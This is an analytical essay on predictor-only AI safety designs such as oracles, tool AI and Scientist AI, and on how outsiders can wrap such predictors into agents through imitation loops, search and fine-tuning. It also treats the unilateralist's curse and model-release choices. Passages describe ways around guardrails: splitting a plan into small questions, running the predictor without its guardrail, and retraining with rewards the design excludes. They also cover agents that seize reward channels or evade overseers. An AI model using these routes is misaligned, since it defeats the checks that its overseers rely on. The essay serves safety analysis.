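# Whether one developer can stop others adding planners to its predictors

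## What predictor-only strategies promise, and who controls the planner

In a predictor-only strategy for AI safety, a developer builds systems that estimate how likely statements or outcomes are, but leaves out the planner, the part that chooses actions towards a goal. Supporters hope to get much of what people want from advanced AI, including forecasts, scientific hypotheses and warnings of danger, without creating a machine with its own goals that might act against human wishes. The strategy determines only what that developer builds, and other people can add a planner themselves.

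A weather service publishes a 70 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Its forecasting model is a *predictor*, which only returns a probability. A gardener who wants healthy tomatoes and a small water bill uses the forecast to compare watering tonight with leaving the hose off, and picks one. A *planner* makes this kind of comparison. The gardener then writes a short program that fetches the forecast every evening, runs the comparison and opens a valve if the tomatoes need water. The program is a *scaffold* (the trade press also says "harness"), which is ordinary code built around a model to send it queries, keep memory and carry out actions. The forecast, comparison and valve together make an *agent*, which pursues a goal although the forecasting model has none. *Wrapping* means putting a predictor inside a scaffold so that the combination works as an agent. The weather service had no say in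 how its forecast was used and may not know about it.

In theory, a predictor and a planner can be separated cleanly. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of a perfectly intelligent agent, has both parts, though no real computer could run it. The predictor considers every program that could have produced the observations so far and gives shorter programs more weight. This weighted mixture yields a probability for any future observation. The planner searches for the actions with the highest expected reward under that mixture. Removing the search leaves a pure predictor. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, pointed out that anyone who reads AIXI's equations closely can see that it would try to gain control of its own reward channel. That failure requires the search, because the predictor alone has no reward to seize.

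### From oracles to Scientist AI

The older name for a question-answering machine of this sort is an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defined an oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Much of the early discussion pictured the oracle as a finished agent locked in a box, so the problem was how to keep it there.

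Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that picture missed an easier option. In a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, the AI safety organisation where Yudkowsky worked (reproduced as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*), he proposed "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. He described tools and agents as two-step programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given the data. In the second step, a tool reports the calculation, while an agent executes the action.

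Karnofsky's tool already contains a planner and lacks only the step that executes the plan. He saw it as a safety advantage that the steps can be separated, because programmers can write the version that reports a plan and not the one that executes it. It also means that a programmer who has the code and prefers an agent has only one instruction to replace.

Most of Yudkowsky's reply concerned how hard it would be to make such a planner safe even if it only made suggestions. No program can check every possible action, so a real planner needs a search method, and the quirks of that method affect its answers. It might suggest a DNA sequence whose effects no human can verify, so whoever approved it would have to trust the planner. He also disputed that software tends to stay advisory. A computer does not ask permission before it reallocates memory, and trading programs place orders on a microsecond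 timescale. Where the drawbacks of human approval outweigh its benefits, programmers usually leave it out. These incentives affect everyone who has the tool, including people who never shared its designer's reasons for limiting it to advice.

Karnofsky had heard a version of this argument from people who told him that competitors would build agents anyway to gain power quickly. He answered that the appropriate remedy was security measures to stop humans from launching unsafe agents, and that more theory about well-behaved agents would not help with people who were already ignoring caution. That seems a fair answer to the Singularity Institute, but it also implies that restraining other people requires something besides tool AI.

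Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer at the Université de Montréal, revived the idea in May 2023. *AI Scientists* described two neural networks. The first, the "AI Scientist", reads observations and generates theories that might explain them, but doesn't run experiments. The second learns from the first how to answer questions. Bengio called it the "AI Agent" because people can ask it how to achieve a goal, and because it can direct actions in the world when the question includes a goal and fresh sensor readings. He judged the AI Scientist alone to be the safest kind of AI.

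### How the Scientist AI design works

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a fuller proposal, a system named Scientist AI, which Bengio's nonprofit LawZero now develops. Its *world model* generates causal theories that could explain the observed data, each with a probability. Its *inference machine* takes a question with its context (X) and a candidate answer (Y), and returns the probability of Y given X. The inference machine does much the same work as the network that Bengio labelled the "AI Agent" in 2023, but it is now part of a system that its designers call non-agentic.

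The system calculates the probability by averaging over theories. Suppose two theories fit a bridge's inspection records, one with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The more likely theory implies a 2 per cent chance that the bridge fails within ten years, and the other implies 40 per cent. The system should return 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.40, or 13.4 per cent. A system that used only the more likely theory would return 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues want the average because it lets a less likely theory raise the estimated risk, and also because it leaves the system no choice about what to answer. Given the world model, each query has one correct number, and training pushes the output towards it, so an answer picked for its effect on the reader would be an error. They acknowledge that in practice the network only approximates the correct number, and they count managing that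 gap as part of the research.

Their case that the result is not an agent rests on what they call three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree:

- *Affordances* are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent and still have none.
- *Goal-directedness* is a preference for one outcome over another. A chess program has it, since it favours winning. A classifier that simply fits its data does not, although one that artificially counts a class twice does.
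- *Intelligence* covers knowledge and the ability to reason with it.

Bengio and colleagues claim that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would therefore mitigate most of the risk of losing control. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, restricts two of them. It is supposed to have no goals, and its only "action" is computing a probability.

Outsiders can supply the two pillars that the design removes, goals and the means to act on the world. A user can state a goal in a sentence, and a scaffold can connect a model to the internet or a laboratory robot. The design keeps intelligence, which is the expensive pillar. The 2025 paper acknowledges in passing that goals can be added from outside, since even a language model trained only to imitate the distribution of human text becomes goal-directed in use if a scaffold writes the goal into its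 input at every step.

The mathematical case followed in mid-2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training could accidentally produce a predictor with hidden goals. Two features of the design are supposed to make this unlikely. First, before training, software rewrites most text as a record that somebody said something, which separates "X is true" from "an author wrote X". A threat in a novel is then evidence about the novelist rather than an example to imitate. Second, training is "consequence-invariant", meaning that the effects of the predictor's deployed answers never serve as a reward. This rules out, for example, rewarding a stock forecast for coming true after it moved the market, which could favour self-fulfilling predictions.

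They derive a bound from these and further assumptions. The probability that training yields a dangerous predictor is at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training error, before training has favoured any of them, and C is the factor by which training might enlarge that share. With invented values of one in a billion for R and a thousand for C, the bound would be one in a million. Nobody has measured either quantity for a working system. They argue that R is small because a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a consistent way across many queries to cause a major harm, and few of the possible predictors do that by chance.

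When a task requires goals or actions, the 2026 design assigns them to the scaffold, which is explicit code that people can audit. A *guardrail* withholds an answer or blocks an action when the predicted risk of harm passes a threshold. This is a sensible way to organise a system that one careful organisation runs from end to end, and it means that whoever writes the scaffold controls the planner.

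### The limit that the designers state

Bengio and colleagues themselves warn, in the executive summary of their 2025 paper, that bad actors could turn the system into an unguarded agent for military or economic purposes by asking it what to do to achieve a goal and feeding back the result of each action. They later add that a user could do this inadvertently, and that the incoming observations could give the combined system situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. They propose guardrails but write that "none of these risks can be mitigated by technical solutions alone", and also call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and international treaties.

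The 2026 paper defines the scope of its guarantee more formally. The guarantee covers misalignment that arises within the predictor, but not misuse by people who deliberately deploy an honest predictor in harmful ways, or the safety of agentic scaffolds that others build on top of it. The abstract ends with the caveat that the guarantees "do not preclude the use of the Predictor as part of an agentic system".

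A proof that a predictor has no hidden goals does not stop other people from adding planners to it, and might make that problem slightly worse, because a predictor without hidden goals is a more reliable component for any planner. If the guarantee holds, the predictor returns equally accurate probabilities to everyone who can query it without a guardrail, including someone who wants to know which of five plans for an attack is most likely to succeed.

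Bengio wrote in 2023 that a recipe for safe AI would not stop ill-intentioned or unwitting people from building unsafe AI, particularly if it gave them a military or market advantage. He said this remaining challenge "seems primarily political and legal", and he wondered whether the current world order was well suited to the coordination required. The designers therefore do not claim that a predictor-only system restrains anyone else, though how much that matters remains open.

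### Whose choice it is

Some critics go further and argue that the distinction between predictor and agent was never very useful. In an online discussion of the 2025 paper, one critic observed that he could train a system only to grade chess moves by quality. The same model could then count as a classifier or a chess player, depending on what someone calls its outputs.

Defenders replied that training matters. At one extreme is a system trained over years of interaction on a company's share price, and at the other is a system trained on an objective that depends only on its outputs and never on what they cause. The first is almost certain to be a powerful agent. Because its outputs are selected for their results, they will tend to change to get around whatever its overseers do to block those results. The second is an oracle, and if it works as specified, it returns the same answer whatever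 the reader plans to do with it (leaving aside self-fulfilling predictions). One defender allowed that a bit of scaffolding might turn the oracle into an agent, but said that having the choice not to add it is an important difference.

This argument holds when a single decision-maker controls the system and prefers caution. For a careful laboratory, a predictor that becomes an agent only when someone adds a planner to it is much better than a system that was an agent from the start. But once a thousand organisations can query the predictor, each can choose whether to add a planner, and the developer makes only one of those choices.

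*Re: Passive AI*, an early mailing-list message by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, contains a possible way out. Bostrom accepted that an unwise asker might put dangerous questions to an oracle, but presumed that the same person would otherwise build an unsafe, world-transforming AI directly. If so, the oracle adds little danger, and it gives wiser people a chance to ask useful questions first. The presumption fits a rival laboratory with its own computing clusters, but not someone who can write a scaffold in an afternoon and could never train the model inside it. The predictor gives that person the one part they could not make themselves, and how many such people there are depends on how they get access to the predictor.

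### What "stop" can mean, and how others get a predictor

Arguments over whether a developer can stop others from adding planners to its predictor often confuse four different achievements. The developer might *prevent* outsiders from ever having a working agent built on the predictor. It might *delay* the agent, which helps only if people use the extra time, for instance to repair vulnerable software or pass a law. It might *discourage* attempts by making them require more money, skill or legal risk, so that fewer people try, though the determined still succeed. Or it might *detect and respond* to an attempt after it begins, by cutting off access, warning the target or calling in the authorities. A measure that fails to prevent can still be worthwhile, but a developer that advertises one of the weaker achievements as prevention is misleading its users.

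How much of each is available depends on how the outsider obtains the predictor. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's learned parameters, and anyone can download, run and alter them. One way to alter them is *fine-tuning*, further training that costs a small fraction of what the original training did. A *model licence*, the developer's private terms for using the weights, may forbid wrapping, but the copy runs on the outsider's own machines. Someone who steals unpublished weights is in the same technical position but has not agreed to any terms.

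With *API access*, customers use the model over a network while its parameters stay on the provider's machines. The provider can refuse any query and can close an account that breaks its *usage policy*, the rules on what customers may do with the model. But the planner runs on the customer's side, so the provider sees only the queries it generates.

The remaining route is *replication*, in which other people train a comparable predictor of their own. They may work from published methods, or save effort through *distillation*, which is training one model on the outputs of another. A developer can slow them somewhat by keeping its methods and outputs to itself. This doesn't work against a competitor who needs neither, so any restraint has to come from shared norms or from *state licensing*, a legal requirement to get an authority's permission before building or running certain systems.

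## How an outsider turns a predictor into an agent

An outsider who wants to turn a predictor into an agent needs a way to choose actions and a way to carry them out. Carrying them out is ordinary programming. The scaffold reads a line such as "open this page" or "run this command", performs the operation, and copies the result (a web page, an error message) into the next query. To choose actions, the outsider can ask the predictor what a capable agent would do next, search through possible actions by their predicted results, or train the predictor further until it writes good actions itself. These methods need different kinds of access, and in published examples the cost ranges from the price of the queries alone to about $18,000 of rented computing.

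### The imitation loop

In the imitation loop, the scaffold gives the predictor a goal and a record of what has happened so far, then prompts it for what an expert with that goal would do next. The predictor returns text that names an action. The scaffold carries it out, adds the result to the record and queries the predictor again. Bengio and colleagues warned about this loop in 2025. It can work even on a model that only predicts human writing, because a likely continuation of a text about someone pursuing a goal describes what that person would do next.

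An outsider needs only the predictor's text output to do this, so API access is enough. The predictor doesn't need a memory, because the outsider's scaffold keeps the record in a file and sends it again with every query. In the 2026 version of Scientist AI, the Predictor keeps nothing from one query to the next, which Bengio and colleagues count as a protection against strategies that need a persistent state. That protection concerns plans the Predictor might form by itself, and it doesn't stop a scaffold from giving the combined system a memory.

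Auto-GPT, an open-source program released in spring 2023, made the method popular. Users typed in a goal, and the program ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with access to the web and stored files. It often repeated itself or strayed from the task, but a hobbyist with an API account could run it without help from OpenAI.

Later experiments measured how well the plain loop performs, usually as a baseline for a better method. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, gave GPT-4o tasks to complete in a web browser. The model chose each action based on the current page and completed 17.6 per cent of 233 tasks on mock websites (a shop, a forum and a classified-ads site), 26 per cent of 100 tasks on live websites, and 20.2 per cent of another 104 live tasks. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026), in *SERA*, report that Qwen 3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight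 model, solved 24.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model must fix without breaking the project's tests.

Both models had already learned to follow instructions, which a pure predictor has not, so these rates probably overstate how well a first attempt at wrapping one would work. The method also has a built-in limit, because when the scaffold prompts a predictor for what an expert would do, the most accurate answer includes any mistakes the expert would make.

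### Search

The scaffold sends the predictor a goal G and a candidate action, and gets back the probability of G if someone takes that action. It does this for every candidate and carries out the one with the highest probability. This search can do better than the people a model might imitate, because it selects actions by their predicted results.

The chess-move classifier from the online discussion of Scientist AI is a very small example of a predictor that an outsider can turn into an agent. A program can play chess by using the unchanged classifier to rate each legal move and then playing the top-rated one. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, so the program needs 20 queries for its first move.

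The predictor only has to supply probabilities. The candidate actions can come from the rules of a game, the list of buttons on a web page, or another language model, which may be much weaker than the predictor.

The wording of a planner's query matters because correlations can mislead. Patients who take a strong drug, for example, may die more often than others because doctors give it to the sickest. A planner needs the probability of recovery if it *makes* the patient take the drug, which statisticians write as P(G | do(action)). The 2026 Scientist AI is meant to answer such queries because its guardrail compares the probability of a named harm if the system releases an answer with the probability if it withholds the answer. An outsider who can query the system freely can run a planner the same way, by replacing the harm with a goal and choosing the action with the highest probability instead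 of applying a threshold. It is therefore hard to build a predictor that works well as a guardrail but can't be used for planning.

Looking more steps ahead takes more queries. If the scaffold has b options at each of d steps and queries the predictor once for every plan of up to d steps, it makes b + b² + … + b^d queries. With ten options, three steps take 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 queries, and six steps take 1,111,110. If each query cost a tenth of a cent, for example, the three-step search would cost $1.11 and the six-step search about $1,111.

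Few planners need to search the whole tree. A scaffold that keeps only the three best plans after each step asks 10 questions, then 30, then 30 again, or 70 in all. A good predictor shortens the search further, since it can estimate from the first action alone how likely the goal is to follow, much as a strong chess player can judge a position without playing out the game. (The question then has to specify who will choose the later steps.)

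Gu and colleagues tested a one-step search with a scaffold named WebDreamer. GPT-4o proposes several actions for the current page and discards the irrelevant ones. For each remaining action, it writes a short description of how the page would change, then grades the imagined result as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The scaffold averages several grades per action as a rough proxy for the probability of success, then executes the action with the highest average. The planner fits in about ten lines of pseudocode.

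Success rose from 17.6 to 23.6 per cent on the mock sites (another table in the paper has 23.2), from 26 to 37 per cent on the 100 live tasks, and from 20.2 to 25 per cent on the other 104. The last gain amounts to five tasks and could be luck, though success rose in all three tests. But tasks on the mock sites took three to four minutes each instead of 70 to 90 seconds.

The gain depended on the quality of the predictor. When Gu and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen2-VL-7B, to predict the results of actions, success on the mock sites was 17.2 per cent, no better than without search. After they trained it on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, success rose to 21.9 per cent. Adding the planner took little work here compared with training the predictor.

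### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning starts with the model's weights and a set of tasks that a program can check. The model attempts each task several times, attempts that pass the check earn a reward, and training adjusts the weights to make the rewarded sequences of actions more likely. The resulting model writes good actions without a separate search procedure. The outsider needs either the weights or a fine-tuning service, in which the provider trains a private copy for the customer and keeps that copy on the provider's machines. Shen and colleagues say that such options are often impractical or too costly for large-scale use with the most advanced closed models.

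This method also undoes the safety argument for a system like Scientist AI. An outsider who holds the weights can resume training with the rewards that the design rules out, and the bound on dangerous predictors doesn't cover the resulting model. Some developers try to make weights harder to retrain in this way.

Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a run of this kind, which the company and a team named Agentica did together on Qwen3-32B. They gave the model four tools (a command line, a search function, a file editor and a way to submit its work) and 4,500 programming tasks, none from the software projects in SWE-bench Verified. An attempt earned 1 if the changed code passed the tests within five minutes, and 0 otherwise. The run took six days on 64 Nvidia H100 processors, and the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23 to 42 per cent.

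Shen and colleagues estimate that the run cost $18,360, assuming $2 per processor-hour. That excludes wages and failed attempts. Together AI reports that training brought no improvement after 100 rounds when it started from versions of Qwen that had first learned from transcripts of Anthropic's Claude, and that two other task collections helped little. Each round of the final run started 512 isolated software environments at once, and at one stage the load from parallel experiments crashed the program that managed the environments. A small company could probably repeat this work, but it would take considerable effort.

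Half a year later, Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, matched DeepSWE's score for about a tenth of the money and without reinforcement learning. Their method is a form of distillation:

1. An open-weight "teacher" model receives a random function from a software project and a vague instruction that it has some type of bug.
2. The teacher changes the code and writes a description of the change.
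3. Working only from the description, the teacher tries to make the same change again.
4. The researchers compare the two versions line by line. If the second contains eight of the first one's ten changed lines, it scores 0.8.
5. They train Qwen 3-32B to imitate transcripts of the teacher's work.

The comparison in step 4 mattered little in tests with up to 7,400 examples, where transcripts that had passed no check trained the model about as well as perfect matches did. An outsider can therefore skip the test environments that gave Together AI so much trouble, although Shen and colleagues warn that correct code may become necessary at a larger scale.

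The table gives the reported computing cost of the extra training and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved. All the models start from Qwen 3-32B. SkyRL-Agent is another project that used reinforcement learning.

| Model | Computing cost | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | $0 | 24.4% |
| SERA, 400 examples | $75 | 33.5% |
| SERA, 3,000 examples | $560 | 39.7% |
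| SERA, 7,400 examples | $1,382 | 44.0% |
| SERA, 16,000 examples | $2,987 | 46.6% |
| SkyRL-Agent | $9,202 | 39.4% |
| DeepSWE | $18,360 | 42.2% |

The comparison is rough, because Together AI let DeepSWE keep a longer record of each task than SERA had in these runs. With a stronger teacher, SERA reached 49.5 per cent, or 54.2 per cent with the longer record. All these scores come from one benchmark, which uses public software projects that Qwen had probably seen in training. The costs exclude making Qwen and the teacher, but an outsider would exclude them too, since other people have already paid for both.

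The next developer pays even less, because Shen and colleagues released their code, their models and 200,000 transcripts. rLLM's *DeepSWE Software Engineering Agent Example* supplies the commands for training and running DeepSWE on a server with eight graphics processors, which would cost $16 an hour at the same rate of $2 per processor. The model card, *DeepSWE Preview*, offers the finished model as a foundation for future coding agents. Someone who only wants a coding agent can download one without training anything. Devstral-Small-2, an open-weight model smaller than Qwen 3-32B, solves 68 per cent of the same benchmark when it has room for a very long record.

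All these projects began with a model that could already write text and call tools. Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to reward, and as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that starts too weak improves slowly or not at all. A predictor that had only returned numbers would make no attempts, so an outsider with its weights would first have to teach it to write actions, perhaps by imitation as in SERA. Nobody in these projects tried that, so the table's prices may not apply to such a predictor.

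### Where wrapping breaks

Errors accumulate over a long task. If each step goes right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all of 20 steps go right only 36 per cent of the time. Gu and colleagues found a version of this problem in WebDreamer, which gained less from looking two or three steps ahead than from looking one step ahead. GPT-4o tended to generate convenient next actions that the predicted page did not offer, so every plan looked fairly good and the scores no longer distinguished better plans from worse ones. Search can make such errors worse, because it picks the highest estimate, and the highest of a thousand noisy estimates is often too high.

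A scaffold can limit the damage by planning again after every real action, as WebDreamer does, but that doesn't help when the action was irreversible, such as submitting an order. The job is easier when an outsider can rehearse in a copy of the environment. On the mock websites, a program that tried actions for real and reset the site to back out of dead ends finished 26.2 per cent of tasks, slightly more than WebDreamer, but it took 12 to 16 minutes per task. This method can't be used on live websites because nobody can reset them.

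The scaffold and the model also have to fit together. A model that can't reliably produce valid tool calls is useless as a coding agent. When Shen and colleagues used SERA inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, SERA finished its edits by calling a "submit" tool that Claude Code doesn't have. A programmer can fix that kind of mismatch quickly.

Missing permissions are a more serious obstacle. A scaffold can do only what its owner's accounts, passwords and machines allow, and accurately predicting what a bank transfer would achieve does not give it access to the account. For some goals, getting this access may well cost more than the planner and the predictor together.

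A planner's search can also fail because the predictor abstains. The 2026 Scientist AI returns "noprediction" instead of a number when its guardrail withholds an answer. This leaves the planner with one option that has no score. The scaffold can drop that option, reword the question or ask another model. If the system abstains on every route to the goal, the search fails, as the system's designers intend.

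Splitting a plan into many small questions weakens this protection. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many releases, each acceptable alone, could add up to a larger effect, so they need a separate assumption about the whole run. An outsider who has the weights can also run the predictor without the guardrail.

### Whether returning only probabilities makes wrapping harder

A predictor like Scientist AI, which returns only probabilities, does make the imitation loop harder, since the loop needs text.

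An outsider could still extract text through yes-or-no questions. With an alphabet of 32 symbols, the scaffold gets the predictor's probability that the next character of the expert's reply is among the first 16, picks a half at random with that probability, and repeats the process on the chosen half. Five questions determine one character, and the finished text is a random sample from the predictor's distribution over the expert's replies. An instruction of 200 characters takes 1,000 queries, while a chat model needs one. The probabilities might also be inaccurate on such unusual questions.

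It's simpler to borrow proposals from another model, but then the agent can do no better than the best proposal. DeepSWE solved 42.2 per cent of problems with a single attempt. With 16 attempts at each problem, at least one was correct in 71 per cent of cases, and a selection system that combined a trained judge model with automatically written tests reached 59 per cent. Replacing the judge with a perfect predictor would have raised this only to 71 per cent, because the remaining problems had no correct attempt to choose. Withholding text therefore gives some protection where only the predictor could generate the right action, such as an unfamiliar route to a chemical, but little where a freely available model can produce a decent list of options.

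A predictor that outputs only probabilities is more convenient for search than a model like GPT-4o. WebDreamer needed GPT-4o to imagine and grade several outcomes for each action to get a usable score, which a well-calibrated predictor would supply in one query.

A useful system may return more than probabilities. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and help design experiments, and the 2026 version can return a number with the statements behind it, such as a proof sketch. If someone asks how likely it is that a goal can be achieved, the explanation might describe a way to achieve it. The developer could withhold explanations from outsiders, but scientists would then lose much of what they wanted the system for, and no outsider could check its reasoning.

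## What happens when many parties each decide alone

Suppose n people can each query a predictor, and each independently has the same probability p of wrapping it for some dangerous purpose within a year. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, that chance is 63 per cent for a hundred people and over 99.9 per cent for a thousand.

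A developer that refuses to build planners sets its own p to zero but doesn't change anyone else's. Among a hundred parties, one such refusal lowers the chance that at least one builds a planner from 63.4 to 63.0 per cent.

Greed and malice can keep p above zero, but Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that it can stay above zero even when everyone means well. When each of several parties can take a step alone, the step is taken more often than it would be if they pooled their judgement. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, and he needed nobody's agreement to act. The rabbits went on to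 destroy large areas of farmland.

### The model

In the model, a step has a true value V, which is positive if the step does good overall and negative if it does harm. Each party sees only V plus its own random error, and acts if this estimate is above zero. When V is negative, a party wrongly acts only if its error is greater than −V, which happens with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x.

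Suppose a harmful step has V = −1, and each party's estimate of V has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A single party takes the step if its error exceeds 1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With five parties, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.84^5, or 58 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent, even though the individual parties are no more reckless in a larger group. The average of their estimates gets more accurate as the group grows, but the outcome depends on the highest estimate. The highest of five such errors is 1.16 on average, enough to make this step look worthwhile. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it and overpay.

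The table extends the example. If every party acted only when its estimate exceeded the threshold in the last column, instead of zero, the total chance of this harmful step would be 5 per cent.

| Parties able to act | Chance that at least one acts | Chance if one party firmly refuses | Threshold for a 5% total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 16% | 0% | 0.6 |
| 2 | 29% | 16% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 58% | 50% | 1.3 |
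| 20 | 97% | 96% | 1.8 |

To keep the overall chance near 5 per cent, each of five parties can have a chance of only about 1 per cent, since 1 − 0.99^5 is roughly 0.05. A normal error exceeds 2.3 about 1 per cent of the time. With a true value of −1, an error of 2.3 gives an estimate of 1.3, so the threshold is 1.3.

Five parties who all use the cautious threshold of 1.3 will still usually take a good step, because only one of them has to clear it. They take it about 90 per cent of the time when V = 1, and about 68 per cent when the benefit is smaller, at V = 0.5. Bostrom and colleagues also calculated the thresholds that give the best average results when the true value follows a normal distribution centred on zero. These are 0.54 for two parties and 1 for four.

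### The principle of conformity

They propose a *principle of conformity*, under which a party acting for the common good should reduce its likelihood of acting alone to a level that would be expected to lift the curse if every party did the same. They describe three ways to do this.

The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This is the best method where it works, but the parties may not know who the others are, and people often disagree even after reading the same briefing. Sharing can also be dangerous, because a developer that has found an alarming use for its predictor can't easily warn every other holder without giving some of them the idea.

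A party can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. Its decision matters only if everybody else has declined, so it should estimate the step's value on the assumption that they have. If four equally well-informed parties considered the same step and declined, a fifth that wants to take it is probably mistaken. Sensible bidders at an auction bid less than they think an item is worth for the same reason.

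Under the last method, parties keep their own opinions and defer only in what they do. Even an arbitrary rule helps. If five parties agree that the tallest of them decides, the chance of the harmful step drops from 58 to 16 per cent, because only that person's error matters. A majority vote reduces it to about 3 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing laws or customs where these would lift the curse, holding a vote where they wouldn't, and imagining the result of a vote where nobody can hold one. They mention that American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to pause recombinant DNA research, until a conference at Asilomar the next year produced guidelines.

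It is hard to say who should vote. Some parties can't take a step only because they decided long ago that it was a bad idea and never developed the means, so a vote limited to those who can act leaves out these sceptics. A predictor-only developer may be in this position. If only the organisations that already run capable planners vote on whether to run bigger ones, a developer that chose not to build any has no say. There is also a case for excluding some parties, such as one that wants a vote but intends to ignore the result.

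The curse can also work in reverse when an agreement needs every party to take part, because any one of them can block it. Suppose five developers would all benefit from signing a pledge not to release their predictors, and the pledge has a true value of 1 but works only if all five sign. With the same errors as before, each developer has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly refusing, so the pledge fails 58 per cent of the time.

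### Releasing a predictor and wrapping one

Before outsiders can get an agent built on someone else's open-weight predictor, a developer has to decide to publish the weights, and then somebody has to decide to add a planner. The unilateralist's curse applies much better to the first decision than to the second.

Only a few organisations can train a leading predictor, so few parties have to decide whether to release one. But a single release supplies everybody, and it matters little which developer makes it. A release is also permanent. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out that developers that publish or leak their weights can't shut down the systems that other people build with them. Developers have no shared procedure for pooling their judgements. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standards for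 when or how to release advanced models openly, and CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* describes the decision as resting solely on each developer's judgement.

Those judgements differ widely. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicting that within a few years everyone would see open-sourcing AI as unwise. It also cites a poll in which experts were split over banning future open models that could help to make weapons of mass destruction. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues in favour of openness, saying that American leadership in AI depends on a strong open ecosystem. Commercial interests probably explain some but not all of this disagreement.

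Careful people could disagree even about the sign of V. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that withholding a model delays only those who lack another route to a similar capability. In his baseline, which uses assumed values, well-resourced adversaries find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years, so withholding delays the defenders longer. Casual wrongdoers, who may have no other route, gain the full capability from a release. Commey compared four policies, from controlled access to release with minimal restrictions, and each was best under some assumptions. The curse operates under this kind of uncertainty. The released predictor might also do more good than harm, in which case the developer who releases it when others would not is right.

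Wrapping fits the model badly because the model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. Each wrapped predictor is a separate agent with its own goal, which can be as good as running the gardener's sprinkler or as bad as automatically searching for a way into a hospital's computers. Averaging everyone's opinion of "wrapping" would therefore produce a fairly meaningless number. Only the model's formula still applies, and only to the small share of people who would pursue something dangerous.

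In an example with invented figures, five developers each have a 10 per cent chance of releasing a predictor, so the chance of at least one release is 41 per cent. A release would reach 100,000 people who could write a scaffold, and one in 10,000 of them would use it for serious harm. The expected number of attempts after a release is therefore ten, and the chance of none is about 1 in 20,000. Halving the share of dangerous users would still leave five expected attempts. If one developer firmly refused to release, the chance of any release would fall to 34 per cent. Refusal has a larger effect when fewer developers have a predictor of that quality. If only one had it, its refusal would prevent a release entirely for as long as its lead lasted and nobody stole the weights.

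### Where the assumptions fail

The parties in the model share a goal and differ only in what they believe, but many people who add planners to predictors want money. Suppose a party expects a private gain worth 0.5 on the model's scale and adds it to its estimate of the common good. Its chance of taking the harmful step rises from 16 to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of five such parties takes it rises from 58 to 84 per cent. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, notes that self-interested parties can also go wrong by overestimating their own gain.

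The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n still applies to people who want to do harm, but humility and pooled judgement won't lower their p, because they aren't making an error. The principle of conformity is therefore advice for developers who decide whether to release and for well-meaning users, and it can't restrain a criminal.

Competition adds a motive between altruism and greed. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rival developers of artificial general intelligence, each of whom may believe that its own system would be safer than the other's. In the model, a developer that fears catastrophe more is more willing to move first, to keep a rival it considers less careful from winning. The paper treats this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse. The mechanism seems different, because it depends on what each developer thinks of its rival rather than on random error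 about a shared step, but it suggests that worried developers won't necessarily have the lowest p.

Errors are rarely independent either, because developers read the same research and hire from the same few companies. If half the variance in each party's error comes from a shared source, the chance that at least one of five parties takes the harmful step falls from 58 to about 41 per cent, and for twenty parties from 97 to about 65 per cent. The curse is weaker because twenty parties with similar opinions behave like a smaller group. But a majority vote is also a weaker remedy, because the shared part of the error doesn't cancel out. The chance that a majority of five wrongly approves the step rises from 3 to about 11 per cent.

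The number of agents that a harm requires matters at least as much. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* concerns biological and other weapons of mass destruction. It was prompted by Anthropic's 2025 statement that it couldn't rule out that its model Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. One malicious user might be enough for such a disaster, so the formula applies directly. Other harms need many agents acting at once. If twenty parties each go ahead with probability 16 per cent, the chance that at least one does is 97 per cent, but the chance that at least five do is only 20 per cent, and the chance that at least ten do is about 0.04 per cent.

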